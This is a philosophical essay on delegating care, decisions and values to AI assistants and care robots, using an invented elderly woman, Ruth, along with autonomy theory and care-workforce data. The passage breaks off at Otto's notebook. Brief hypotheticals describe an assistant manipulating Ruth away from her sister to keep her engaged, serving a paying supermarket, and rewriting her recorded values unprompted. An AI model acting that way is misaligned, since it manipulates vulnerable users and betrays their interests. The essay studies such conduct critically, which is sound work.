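# Handing Human Responsibilities to AI Caregivers and Institutions: Dependence, Autonomy and Self-Governance

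## What is handed over, and what autonomy means

People often hand parts of their lives to others. They hire accountants, and they leave their children instructions for when they can no longer speak for themselves. Since the early 2020s, many have given some of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to programs that converse in ordinary language and now, in small numbers, to robots. *Handover* is the step-by-step transfer of a responsibility from a person or a whole society to a machine or to an institution that machines run. Engineers can say what these systems are able to do, but how much someone can hand over and still run their own life is a question for ethics and political philosophy. People in those fields argued over earlier versions of it, about doctors, guardians and states, long before AI.

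### Four levels of handover

An invented case helps distinguish the stages. Ruth is 78, lives alone and has early memory loss. Her daughter sets up an AI assistant on Ruth's phone and on a speaker in the kitchen. At first Ruth hands over only *tasks*. The assistant keeps her diary and reminds her to take her pills. She knows what the pills are for but wants help remembering to take them on time.

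By winter, Ruth is tired of shopping and filling in forms. The assistant picks her groceries, changes her electricity supplier and writes her letters, most of which she signs after a glance. She has handed over *decisions*, because she still cares about the same things but the assistant now chooses how to use her money and words for them.

Then she falls out with her sister over an old promise about their mother's house, and later cannot recall how the quarrel began. She asks the assistant whether the quarrel is worth continuing and whether the promise still binds her, and she follows its advice. She has now begun to hand over *value judgements* about what matters, how much it matters, and what she owes to whom.

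Eventually, on bad days, Ruth asks the assistant what sort of person she is. It has stored years of her letters and conversations, and it uses them to answer that she is stubborn, hates hospitals, and would want her sister at the funeral. Her doctor and her daughter start asking it too. Ruth has now handed over the *upkeep of values and identity*, which is the continuing work of remembering, testing, revising and living by what one cares about.

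The levels are ordered by how much Ruth gives up, which has little to do with how hard the work is for a machine. Comparing electricity tariffs may well take more computation than advising a woman to forgive her sister. People also don't have to move through the levels in order. Someone may ask a chatbot whether to leave a marriage without ever letting it do the shopping.

At which level, if any, should Ruth stop, and does the answer change when a whole society does the same? A pensions ministry can use software to send out payments, and later let the software decide who qualifies. A parliament could ask a model how much weight the old should have against the young. It could finally ask the model to work out what the country stands for from everything its citizens have written. Ruth's memory loss gives her a reason to hand over decisions, and a country has no such reason. Her daughter can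 also unplug the speaker, but it is much less clear who could switch off a system that a country relies on.

### Competence and authenticity

On most accounts, Ruth stands to lose her autonomy, which is her capacity to decide and act on values that are her own. *Self-governance* is autonomy in practice, whether a person is running their own life or a people is running its common affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) sorts the usual conditions for autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions cover rational thought, self-control, and freedom from debilitating illness and systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense their own, which often means that the person can reflect on and endorse them.

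Ruth could lack either competence or authenticity without lacking the other. Memory loss reduces her competence when she decides to write to her sister and has forgotten the decision by lunchtime. A system that had spent months steering her away from her sister to keep her talking to it would make her wishes less authentic, though her reasoning might be as sharp as ever. The second case also shows why autonomy differs from freedom. Ruth is free to telephone her sister because nothing stops her, but her autonomy also depends on where her wish not to call came from.

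Philosophers have had more trouble with authenticity than with competence. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a person acts autonomously when they wholeheartedly want to be moved by the desire that moves them. Critics ask what this "identification" with a desire means. If it means only acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, an addict can identify with the addiction. If it means approving of the desire, people are not autonomous when they act on faults they disapprove of, even when those faults are plainly their own. The account also leads to a regress, because manipulation can shape Ruth's reflections on her desires as easily as the desires themselves. Those reflections would need to be checked by further reflections, and so on.

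One repair is a historical account of autonomy, which considers how a person came to hold a value. This matters a good deal for handover, because an assistant that has advised Ruth for years is part of how she formed many of her views. Influence alone cannot undermine autonomy, since everyone is influenced by the people who raised them and nobody would then be autonomous. A historical account therefore needs a way to identify which influences distort, and it seems hard to apply to Ruth without some record of what the assistant told her and why.

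Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can autonomously choose to live under another's direction. On a *procedural* view, the choice is autonomous if the person reached it through sound reasoning, free of manipulation. Others require *substantive independence*, so that a person whose later choices are under someone else's command is not autonomous, however freely they entered the arrangement. Critics object that this stricter view builds a preference for certain ways of life into the definition of autonomy, and so denies autonomy to a nun under a vow of obedience, for example. If the procedural view is right, Ruth could in principle hand over everything and remain autonomous. On the stricter view, she would cease to be autonomous past a certain point, even if she had agreed to the arrangement.

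It also matters which standard of autonomy is applied. *Basic* autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself. Most adults have it, and it protects them from others who would run their lives for their own good. *Ideal* autonomy is complete authenticity, without any manipulation or self-distortion, and few people or none attain it. A critic who complains that Ruth's letters are no longer wholly hers is holding her to the ideal, which most people who sign a solicitor's draft would also fail to meet. A court that asks whether she can still sign a contract is testing basic autonomy, and failing to meet the ideal is no reason to deny someone that status.

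Autonomy may also involve more than capacity. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that using the capacity is part of being autonomous, so a person who could run their own life but never does lacks something, even if everyone around them shows respect. They also count respect from others and self-respect as parts of autonomy, and treat money, law, culture and information as preconditions. On their account, someone whose capacity has fallen short through age or disability keeps a right to take part in governing their life. They also hold that some restrictions affect autonomy more than others. Having to stop at a red light barely affects a person's autonomy, whereas a ban on practising their religion affects it gravely. By the same measure, pill reminders should worry Ruth's friends less than advice about her promises. Engineers use the word in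 a thinner sense, which Laitinen and Sahlgren call functional autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner has it because it runs without outside control. A care robot can be autonomous in that sense without affecting whether its owner is autonomous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease who still holds values, such as her family ties or a belief in helping others, but whose short-term memory is too poor for her to work out how to act on them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that autonomy requires both the capacity to value and the ability to work out how to act on those values. He therefore thought that such a patient is no longer autonomous and that the wishes she had before the illness should govern her care. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that the capacity to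 value is what counts. On her view, the patient's present values keep their authority, and those around her should help her act on them.

If Jaworska is right, an assistant that helps Ruth visit her sister on the right day could preserve her autonomy, even if she could never make the trip alone. Jaworska's view also gives more reason to worry about the upper levels, because a machine that supplies Ruth with her values affects the ability that gives her wishes their authority. If Dworkin is right, then once Ruth can no longer run her life by her own judgment, the thing to protect is an accurate account of the woman she was.

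### Delegation, deference, substituted judgement and dependence

People use "relying on AI" to describe several relationships that affect autonomy differently. *Delegating* means giving another party a job while keeping the authority to direct it and take it back. Ruth delegates when she tells the assistant to order the usual groceries, finds that it has bought the wrong tea, and tells it to change the order. She still makes the final decision, based on her own values.

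*Deference* means accepting another's judgement in place of one's own. Few people would object when Ruth defers to her pharmacist, who warns her that grapefruit interferes with one of her pills. But when she believes that an old promise no longer binds her only because the assistant says so, many philosophers sense that something has gone wrong, though they disagree about what. Some feel a similar unease about borrowed judgements of taste. It also matters whether she defers in action or in belief. She might apologise to her sister because the assistant advised it, while privately thinking she was right, or she might come to believe that she was wrong simply because the assistant said so. Laitinen and Sahlgren also worry that growing deference to algorithms makes it doubtful whether people's choices are authentic and may wear down their capacity to choose.

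*Substituted judgement* is deciding for someone as they would have decided for themselves. Suppose Ruth falls and lies unconscious in hospital, and her daughter must say whether doctors should put her on a ventilator. The daughter should work out what Ruth would have chosen, even if she herself would choose differently in Ruth's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a legal order of priority for such decisions. Instructions that the patient left in advance come first. Without them, the person deciding reconstructs the patient's choice from past decisions and values, and considers what would be good for the patient in general only when that is impossible. All of this applies to people who have lost the capacity to decide the matter at hand, so if Ruth could still answer, her doctors would have to ask her.

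*Dependence* is needing another party in order to live or function as one does. If Ruth could not stay in her flat without the pill reminders, she depends on the assistant, but we can't tell from that alone whether she is less autonomous. A man who depends on a motorised wheelchair to cross a room still goes where he likes. Supporters of relational autonomy, the view that relationships form and sustain a person's autonomy, would add that nobody was ever independent.

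An arrangement can pass from one of these relations to another without any change in the software. In March, Ruth delegates her letters to an assistant and reads each one before she signs it. By autumn she has stopped reading them. She still has the authority to correct the assistant, but it is of little use if she doesn't look at the work, so she is in effect deferring. A year later she can't follow a letter to its end, and the assistant writes what it predicts she would have written, an arrangement that neither Ruth nor anyone else chose.

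### AI caregivers in 2026

An *AI caregiver* is a robot or software system that looks after a person's bodily, practical or emotional needs. The devices already in people's homes are mostly small. Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), an AFP report, describes Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone in Yongin and spends her days with a childlike AI doll that sings to her and greets her when she comes home. She says she prefers it to people. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that hospitals and care homes in France are testing conversational robots and an AI voice with patients.

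Some machines help with daily tasks as well as providing company. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, follows Brian Marquis of New Hampshire, who is 59 and has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. Several times a day, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting rolls into his living room. It asks whether he wants to exercise, waits for a yes or no, and plays a workout video on its screen. It also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water. His wife, who uses a wheelchair, looked for a robot after the couple could not find enough human help. In the terms used for Ruth's case, the robot handles tasks, and Brian can still refuse it.

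Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) reports from a Shenzhen nursing home where robots led residents in tai chi, recited a poem and played Chinese chess. A company press release on APOC Wire, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), announced that the care-home operator Charm Care would invest ¥300 million in a maker of humanoids, with which it began experiments in July 2026. In China, the first hundred SeeLight S1 household robots have gone into home testing. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that one of them fetched bread, heated fried chicken and served breakfast in under eight minutes, though in a model apartment. The Associated Press judged in May that humanoids were still far from useful in most homes,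 and noted that a robot could injure a frail person if it tripped. Most of these accounts come from manufacturers or from reporters on a visit, so they show what the machines can do in favourable conditions but very little about how people fare with them over a year.

The systems that reach furthest into Ruth's upper levels are general-purpose chatbots, which have no body. They will write a letter, weigh a quarrel or describe a person's character on request, and some people use them for personal advice although nobody sold them as carers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and they list risks to human autonomy among the technology's risks to society as a whole. A chatbot that already handles someone's letters is much closer to taking over that person's life than a robot that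 cannot yet be trusted on the stairs.

### Why demand is growing

Demand for AI caregivers comes largely from a shortage of human ones. Across 31 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), there were on average 5 paid long-term care workers for every 100 people aged 65 and over in 2013, and still 5 in 2023. Norway had 13.0 and Greece 0.2. Employers struggle to recruit because the work is badly paid, physically and mentally demanding, often part-time or temporary, and little recognised. Migrants fill part of the gap. In 26 European member countries, the foreign-born share of these workers rose from 14% in 2014 to 21% in 2024. The OECD's *International Migration Outlook 2026* includes a special chapter on what migrant labour can contribute.

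The need for care is rising faster than the number of care workers. In a 2023 chapter for the OECD, Lis, Boulhol and colleagues projected that ageing alone would raise demand for care workers by 22% over a decade, or by 32% if incomes also rose and productivity did not. Over roughly the same decade, they expected the working-age population to shrink by 2% on average, and by more than 10% in countries such as Germany, Italy and Korea. Families already do much of the work. About one in eight people aged 50 and over gives informal care, according to the OECD's *Ageing and long-term care*. *Future long-term care expenditure trajectories across OECD countries*, a 2026 working paper, projects that public spending on long-term care will almost double by 2050, to 2.8% of GDP.

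Machines will not close this gap soon. Lis and colleagues found that only 1% of care providers in Japan and the United Kingdom used expensive equipment such as robots, and they expected technology to support care workers in their core tasks, not replace them. Even if productivity in care grew by half a percent a year, demand for workers would still rise by a projected 27%. The shortage also has causes that governments could address without robots, chiefly low pay. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford ethicist Emmer De Albuquerque Green warns that people may lose access to the human contact they want if policymakers treat technology as the answer and do not also invest in human support.

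Still, comparing a machine with a good human carer can mislead, because many people have no carer. Among people over 65 in OECD countries who have difficulty with three or more everyday activities, about a quarter receive no care, paid or unpaid. For them, the alternative to an assistant is no help at all, which makes the lower levels of handover easier to defend. The upper levels are still harder to defend, since lacking help with dressing and cooking is no reason to let a machine decide which promises to keep.

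### Five positions

Writers on the question fall roughly into five camps. Some hold that each person must look after their own values, because values that someone else remembers, tests and revises are no longer fully that person's own. Others reply that people can govern themselves by delegating, provided they set the terms and can take the job back. Defenders of relational autonomy doubt that people are as self-sufficient as both views assume, and argue that people have always depended on others to remain who they are. A more radical group thinks that if machines come to judge both ethics and facts better than people do, people would have good reason to hand them the decisions. The fifth camp warns of *gradual disempowerment*, in which machines replace people in the economy, culture and the state, and people lose influence there without anyone seizing power. This camp sees the main danger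 in institutions that no longer need people and so have less reason to serve them.

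## The case that each person must look after their own values

Some people hold that looking after one's own values, unlike other work, cannot be delegated without losing something, however well the new keeper does it. They need not object to machines that shop or fill in forms. Writers often treat three arguments for this view as one: that values kept by someone else stop being one's own, that judgement weakens without use, and that a person who does right on someone else's word doesn't understand why it is right. The arguments rest on different premises, so a person could accept one and reject the others.

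### Values in another's keeping

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant defined "minority", which other translators call immaturity, as the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. People bring it on themselves when they have the understanding but lack the courage to use it. Kant thought that most people gladly stay minors because it is comfortable. They can pay for a book that understands for them, a doctor who decides their diet, and "a spiritual advisor who has a conscience for me". The doctor takes over only decisions about diet, whereas the spiritual advisor takes over value judgements.

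Kant allowed a person to put off thinking a matter through for a while, but not to give it up for good. He held that if a church bound itself by oath to an unalterable creed, to keep its members under permanent guardianship, the contract would be void no matter who ratified it. But he mostly scolds his readers for cowardice here, and does not explain why they could not hire someone else to act as their conscience.

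Christine Korsgaard, a modern Kantian, offers an explanation in her Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). She says that animals act on their desires, while people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Once they ask, they cannot go on until they answer. No outside authority can settle the question for them, because they can also step back from a command and ask why they should obey it. They therefore need a principle they have adopted themselves. Which principle they adopt depends on what Korsgaard calls a *practical identity*, a description under which a person values themselves, such as being someone's friend or belonging to a religion.

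Suppose the assistant tells Ruth to forgive her sister. On Korsgaard's account, this advice gives Ruth one more thing to consider, but she still has to decide whether it is a reason to forgive. If she decides that it is, because sisters ought to make up, the value is hers. If she acts on the advice without asking whether it is a reason, it moves her much as a craving would. Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, adds that an action belongs to a person only when it comes from the person as a whole, rather than from a force working in or on them.

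Harry Frankfurt's account of identification supports a similar conclusion. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) summarises Frankfurt's example of two drug addicts, one who rejects his craving and one who approves of it. Only the willing addict identifies with his desire. Frankfurt uses the term *wanton* for a creature that has no such attitudes towards its own desires. An assistant that had read the unwilling addict's diary could report, perhaps very accurately, that he hates his craving, but it could not take that attitude on his behalf.

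In her later book *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard argues that this work never ends, because people decide who to be whenever they choose an action. Chappell's 2010 review of the book describes her discussion of a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian nobleman is a socialist but expects to become conservative when he is old and rich. He draws up a plan to give his land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. In effect, he has made her responsible for maintaining his ideals. Korsgaard asks, if the wife can hold to the plan, "why can't he?" In her view, he is treating his future opinions as something he can only predict, when he should be deciding now whether they would be justified. Chappell notes an exception for someone whose agency is badly impaired, for example by mental illness.

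This argument applies to the top level of handover and part of the level below it. Ruth's values are unaffected when the assistant buys her tea. She can even let it do some of the work of maintaining them, such as remembering, which people have always used diaries to help with. But she has to test her values, revise them and live by them herself. If she leaves that to the assistant, it will only be keeping a record of values she no longer holds.

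The obvious reply is that everyone's values come from others. If values that Ruth learned from her mother can be her own, it isn't clear why values she learns from a machine can't be. Callard accepts that parents, teachers and lovers transform people, but says that they "assist, rather than substitute for" the person's own activity. A teacher can play a pupil a hundred records, but the pupil has to keep listening until he begins to care about the music. On this view, where a value came from matters less than who did the work of coming to hold it, and a machine could help as a teacher does. Callard also thinks that the approval Korsgaard and Frankfurt describe cannot by itself give people new values, because people can only approve of a value using values they already have. To gain new ones, they have to look up to the person they hope to become and make clumsy attempts at being that person.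 This correction doesn't support delegation, because it leaves the person with more work to do.

Korsgaard's own reasoning creates a harder problem. She argues that people cannot be wantons, because someone who acts on every passing desire has in effect adopted the principle that passing desires are reasons. By the same logic, if Ruth does whatever the assistant recommends, she has adopted the principle of obeying it. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, likewise sees no reason why a person could not defer autonomously. Korsgaard would say that some principles, such as acting on whims, leave a life in disorder, but a consistent adviser might make Ruth's life more orderly than it was before. The argument therefore shows that obedience would be the only value Ruth held directly, and that everything else she seemed to care about would depend on it, but it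 does not prove that she would stop being an agent. Anyone who calls that dependence a loss must also claim that it is better for Ruth to care about her sister directly than on instruction.

### Judgement and practice

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill makes a claim of this kind about people who live by custom. He grants that customs are evidence of what others have learned from experience, and so deserve some deference. But that experience may have been narrow, or people may have misread it, and even a sound custom may not suit a particular person. Even when a custom is both sound and suitable, Mill argues, someone who follows it merely because it is the custom makes no choice. He thought that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only in choosing, and that these powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used".

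A good enough assistant could overcome Mill's worries about narrow experience and poor fit, since it could draw on far more experience than any village has and tailor its advice to Ruth. His point about exercising judgement would apply even to an assistant that never made a mistake. Mill accepts that people might keep to a good path without using their own judgement, but asks what they would then be worth as human beings. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, try legal cases and even say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the stunted people of his own day for such machines. He values the use of judgement for its own sake, as well as for the decisions it produces.

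Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, has developed the muscle comparison into a theory. Sociologists had already studied how automation devalued the skills of machinists and artisans. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, argues that technology could do the same to moral skills, although it could also help people build new ones. As Wong (2019) explains in *Rituals and Machines*, Vallor reasons that virtues resemble practical skills because people acquire them through particular practices, with repetition and feedback. If a machine takes over the practice, people may lose the skill or never acquire it. One of Vallor's examples is care. A nurse must know what a patient needs and how to provide it in a comforting way, and nurses learn the latter only through experience with patients.

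In that example, the carer loses the skill. If the assistant kept Ruth company on her bad evenings, Ruth might be quite content, but her daughter would get less practice at being patient. Vallor (2011), in *Carebots and Caregivers*, had already argued that caring has moral value for carers, which counts alongside its effects on the people they look after. She does not oppose care robots. A robot that took over the most exhausting jobs could leave Ruth's daughter with enough energy to sit and talk.

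Muriel Leuenberger, an ethicist at the University of Zurich, is concerned that AI could weaken people's ability to work out who they are. In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'* (2024), she argues that people partly choose their identities, so an AI that infers someone's identity from their data is wrong to treat it as simply a fact to discover. People who always let an AI find their music, career or political candidate may forget how to do it themselves. They may also grow into the AI's description of them, because it keeps showing them whatever suits that description. She thinks even bad choices can be useful, since someone who moves to a city that makes them unhappy may take up a new hobby there. Designers could build systems that broaden people's tastes, but she thinks that in practice they do not. An assistant that only matched Ruth's known preferences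 would spare her some mistakes, but it might also keep her from changing after it began to collect her letters.

People who rely heavily on AI assistants may lose confidence as well as skill. Frank (2023), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risks of Infantilization*, compares them to a friend who cannot choose a lunch or a haircut without asking their partner. Even if the partner always chooses well, the friend stops trusting their own judgement, and Frank considers that trust a foundation of self-respect.

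The argument from practice can apply at any level of handover, but only where the skill is worth keeping. Few people need to be good at comparing electricity tariffs, and Ruth's character will not suffer if she forgets how. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that delegating technical work can free people to develop judgement and virtue. It also warns that people who always delegate the same kind of task first may lose the skill behind it, and that there is no sure way to prevent this.

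How routine a task looks is also a poor guide to whether the skill matters. Ruth's assistant drafts both her apology to her sister and her complaint to the electricity company. Both look like paperwork, but people learn to apologise partly by searching for the words, so she has more reason to write the apology herself, even if she writes it badly.

Green (2025), in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, would set the limit on delegation much lower. He fears that people who choose only their ends and leave every means to AI will become "enslaved masters" who can achieve nothing alone, and that nudges and recommendations will then distort their ends too. That seems too strong for Ruth's groceries, since plenty of people have had cooks and secretaries and still thought for themselves. Green would answer that when people delegate to a cook, some human still knows how to cook and can explain it.

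There is little evidence on whether people lose moral judgement in this way. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mostly conceptual work on moral deskilling. Wong objects instead that if moral skill depends on each person's deliberate effort, it is easy to blame individuals for losing it, although they have little control over which practices survive around them.

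Some people can no longer look after their own values, and both Kant and Mill make exceptions for them. Kant's charge of self-incurred minority does not apply to someone who lacks the understanding. Mill limits his doctrine to people "in the maturity of their faculties", and says that those who still need others to take care of them must be protected from their own actions. Neither would blame Ruth for relying on the assistant on a bad day.

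But the exemption is easy to abuse. Mill himself extended it to whole societies he considered backward, and accepted despotism as a legitimate way to govern them. Kant warned that guardians keep people in a walking cart and then frighten them with the dangers of walking alone, though a few falls would teach them to walk. Ruth's family could easily decide too early that she can no longer make her own choices. If the assistant already did everything for her, they would have little chance to discover their mistake.

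### Knowing what is right without knowing why

Even if the assistant's advice is correct and Ruth's judgement is sound, it would seem odd for her to defer to the assistant on a moral question. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. They can reasonably take a friend's word on whether animals suffer. It seems stranger to take the friend's word that eating animals is wrong without hearing why. Hills calls a moral verdict given without reasons *pure moral testimony*.

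Hills accepts that moral testimony can give a person knowledge, but thinks it usually cannot give them *moral understanding*, which she describes as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why a promise no longer binds her can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work from the reason to the verdict and from the verdict back to the reason, both in this case and in new, similar ones. People develop these abilities through practice, so they cannot get them just by being told the verdict.

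Understanding would help Ruth with her next promise, when the assistant may not be there. Hills also connects understanding with *morally worthy* action, which is doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant described two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who does it only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he has not acted on the reasons that make it right. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's earlier distinction between a person who is her own moral compass and one who merely has access to a compass, as Ruth does through the speaker in her kitchen.

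The argument applies mainly to value judgements, though not to all of them equally. Howell, who imagines an app called Google Morals, distinguishes several kinds of moral deference. He sees little wrong with *empirical* deference, in which Ruth follows the assistant because it has the facts, such as what she and her sister wrote to each other years ago. He is somewhat troubled by *derivative* deference, in which the assistant applies her own values to a hard case, especially if she cannot tell whose values it is using. He is most troubled by *foundational* deference, in which she takes from the assistant a value she did not have before.

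A chatbot usually gives reasons for its verdict, and Hills does not object to advice that a person weighs critically. But not everyone weighs it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) describes users who asked an AI's permission for choices about spending, dating and careers, and replied to its answers with phrases such as "I'll do it".

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch defends deferring to others even on purely moral questions. He argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. Deferring to someone who judges a moral matter more reliably reduces that risk, so it can be admirable and sometimes required. The argument is strongest when a mistake would harm other people. Suppose Ruth has to decide whether an old promise obliges her to give her sister half of their mother's house. If she relies on her own shaky judgement for the sake of practice,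 and wrongly decides that it doesn't, her sister loses her half of the house.

Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and racism but is bad at recognising all but the most blatant cases. Jones thinks he should accept the word of women who can see what he cannot. Hills concedes that some people do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, just as someone who cannot stop at one glass of wine should not copy a temperate friend who can. Moral understanding is therefore an ideal, and deference is not wrong just because it falls short of it. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, adds that even if testimony gives people less than understanding, they are not necessarily better off ignoring it.

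Enoch also tries to explain why deference still feels wrong. He argues that moral emotions respond to particular good or bad things, not to rightness in the abstract. If Ruth apologises only because an expert has told her it is right, she wants to do the right thing but may feel nothing about her sister's hurt. Howell's explanation is similar. A belief Ruth takes on someone else's word may be cut off from her feelings, intuitions and motives, and so reflect little of her character.

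Howell's explanation also suits someone with memory loss better than Hills's does. He describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, but cannot explain her reasons. By Hills's standard she lacks understanding, yet Howell finds her admirable. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa also objects that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it neglects what people learn from their own experience. Ruth may lose the ability to explain her kindness long before she stops being kind. If so, it would be a mistake to hand her moral life to the assistant just because she could no longer give reasons.

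Enoch's argument is convincing where Ruth's choice could wrong somebody and a better judge is available. It gives her much less reason to ask the assistant what sort of person she should be, since a mistake there may harm no one else, and it is unclear what would make the assistant the better judge. Even over the house, she can consider the assistant's view without obeying it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people treat an AI's output as one reason to weigh with the rest of their evidence, not as a replacement for judgement. If the assistant disagreed with her, Ruth could reconsider the question and try to find out why it disagreed.

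### What Ruth can hand over

This gives Ruth little reason to cancel the pill reminders or do her own shopping. But she would do better to ask the assistant to find the old letters than to judge the quarrel for her, and to write the apology herself and let it check the spelling. Mill's hope that practice improves judgement hardly applies to someone whose illness is getting worse, but his view that using judgement is worthwhile in itself still does.

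It is harder to know what to do on the bad days, when Ruth asks the assistant who she is. Howell gives the example of a man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should probably accept that belief. But if he has forgotten his values and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems a mistake to adopt that belief because of the discovery alone, even though nobody is manipulating him and the source is his own past self. Similarly, the assistant may be right that Ruth has always hated hospitals and wanted her sister at the funeral, but for those to be her values now, she has to hear them and find that she still agrees.

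That might take Ruth a minute on a good day, and on Korsgaard's account the values would then be hers, even if she hadn't remembered them herself. Her daughter therefore has reason to go through the assistant's description with her on good days and let her change it. If Jaworska is right that people can still value things after they lose the ability to plan, Ruth may be able to say "yes, that's me" well after she has stopped managing her own affairs.

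Eventually she may not be able to do even that. Korsgaard's question about the nobleman would then have an answer: since Ruth could no longer hold to her ideals herself, her daughter could reasonably do so for her. The daughter would be acting loyally on a record of what her mother valued. But if the assistant started revising that record on its own, and predicted that Ruth would have forgiven her sister by now, Ruth would still not have forgiven her, and the daughter would have no good reason to tell the sister that Ruth had.

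## The case that delegating can be a way of governing oneself

Korsgaard thought the young nobleman who made his wife the keeper of his ideals was avoiding a decision he should have made himself. Defenders of delegation think people can have good reasons to do something similar. Someone who knows they are forgetful, easily tempted or badly informed may stay truer to their values by giving part of the work to somebody else, on terms they set themselves.

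### Binding a later self

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they follow the earlier order. Philosophers use the term *Ulysses contract* for an arrangement like this, in which someone tells others in advance to override what he or she will say later.

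Some people with bipolar disorder know from experience that mania will lead them to spend their savings and refuse treatment, all while feeling better than ever. When they are well, they can draw up an advance agreement with a psychiatrist that describes the first signs of an episode, names the treatment they want, and asks staff to give it even if the patient objects. Dutch law provides for such agreements, though many legal systems give them little force.

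Staff who follow the agreement override the patient's present wishes, but they act on her own instructions rather than their idea of what would be good for her. The case also differs from the nobleman's. He expected to change his mind while his faculties were intact, so Korsgaard could fairly ask why he couldn't hold to the plan himself. The manic patient can answer that her illness impairs the faculties she would need to hold to hers.

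A Ulysses contract is therefore easiest to defend when the later self is impaired, and much harder when the later self merely disagrees. Someone has to judge at the time whether the person is impaired, and under the agreement they must discount what that person says. Psychiatric patients have some protection because their episodes end. A patient who has recovered can say whether she is glad that staff held her to the agreement, and can rewrite it if she isn't. Ruth may never recover enough to do that, which is one reason philosophers disagree about whether wishes from before dementia should govern care afterwards.

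She can still bind herself in advance on a small scale. In March she could tell her bank to hold any payment over £500 until her daughter confirms it. Getting around a fixed rule in banking software is harder than persuading a person or a chatbot to ignore an earlier instruction.

### Obeying for one's own reasons

A Ulysses contract covers only what a person anticipated. Most delegation is more open-ended, since people follow advisers whose instructions they could not have written themselves. The philosopher Robert Wolff held that accepting anyone's authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts this view with that of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that obeying could be a way of using one's own judgement.

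Raz's central idea is the *normal justification thesis*. It holds that one party normally has authority over another if treating its directives as binding would help the other comply better with reasons that already apply to them than trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, Ruth takes a blood thinner and has good reason to avoid both a stroke and a bleed. She is more likely to avoid both by taking the dose her doctor sets than by working one out herself.

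The directive then replaces her own calculation. If she averaged the doctor's figure with her own hunch, she would lose the benefit of asking. Raz calls such a directive an *exclusionary reason*, because it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. He also says the authority should base its directives on reasons that apply to the person anyway. An assistant that chose Ruth's groceries because a supermarket paid its maker would fail this requirement, even if the food was good.

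Raz also sets an *independence condition*, under which authority is legitimate only where it is better to get the matter right than to decide it for oneself. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains that, for Raz, people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by choosing projects, commitments and relationships, so they sometimes have reason to decide for themselves even when someone else would decide better. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board. But if deciding it were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might lack authority over her on that matter.

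Ruth's electricity tariff is like the inflatable toys, but her quarrel with her sister is different because deciding how to treat her sister is part of being a sister.

In reply to Wolff, Raz says that autonomy does not require people to decide every question on its merits. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he compares following an authority with taking advice or using a technical device. In each case, people keep their "ultimate self-reliance" because they use their own judgement to decide whom or what to rely on. If that is right, Ruth governs herself when she follows her doctor, but only if she has some basis for thinking the doctor knows best.

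### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a bolder argument in 1998, which implies that some apparent delegation isn't delegation. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, whereas Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind, and he believed that the museum was at that address even before he looked.

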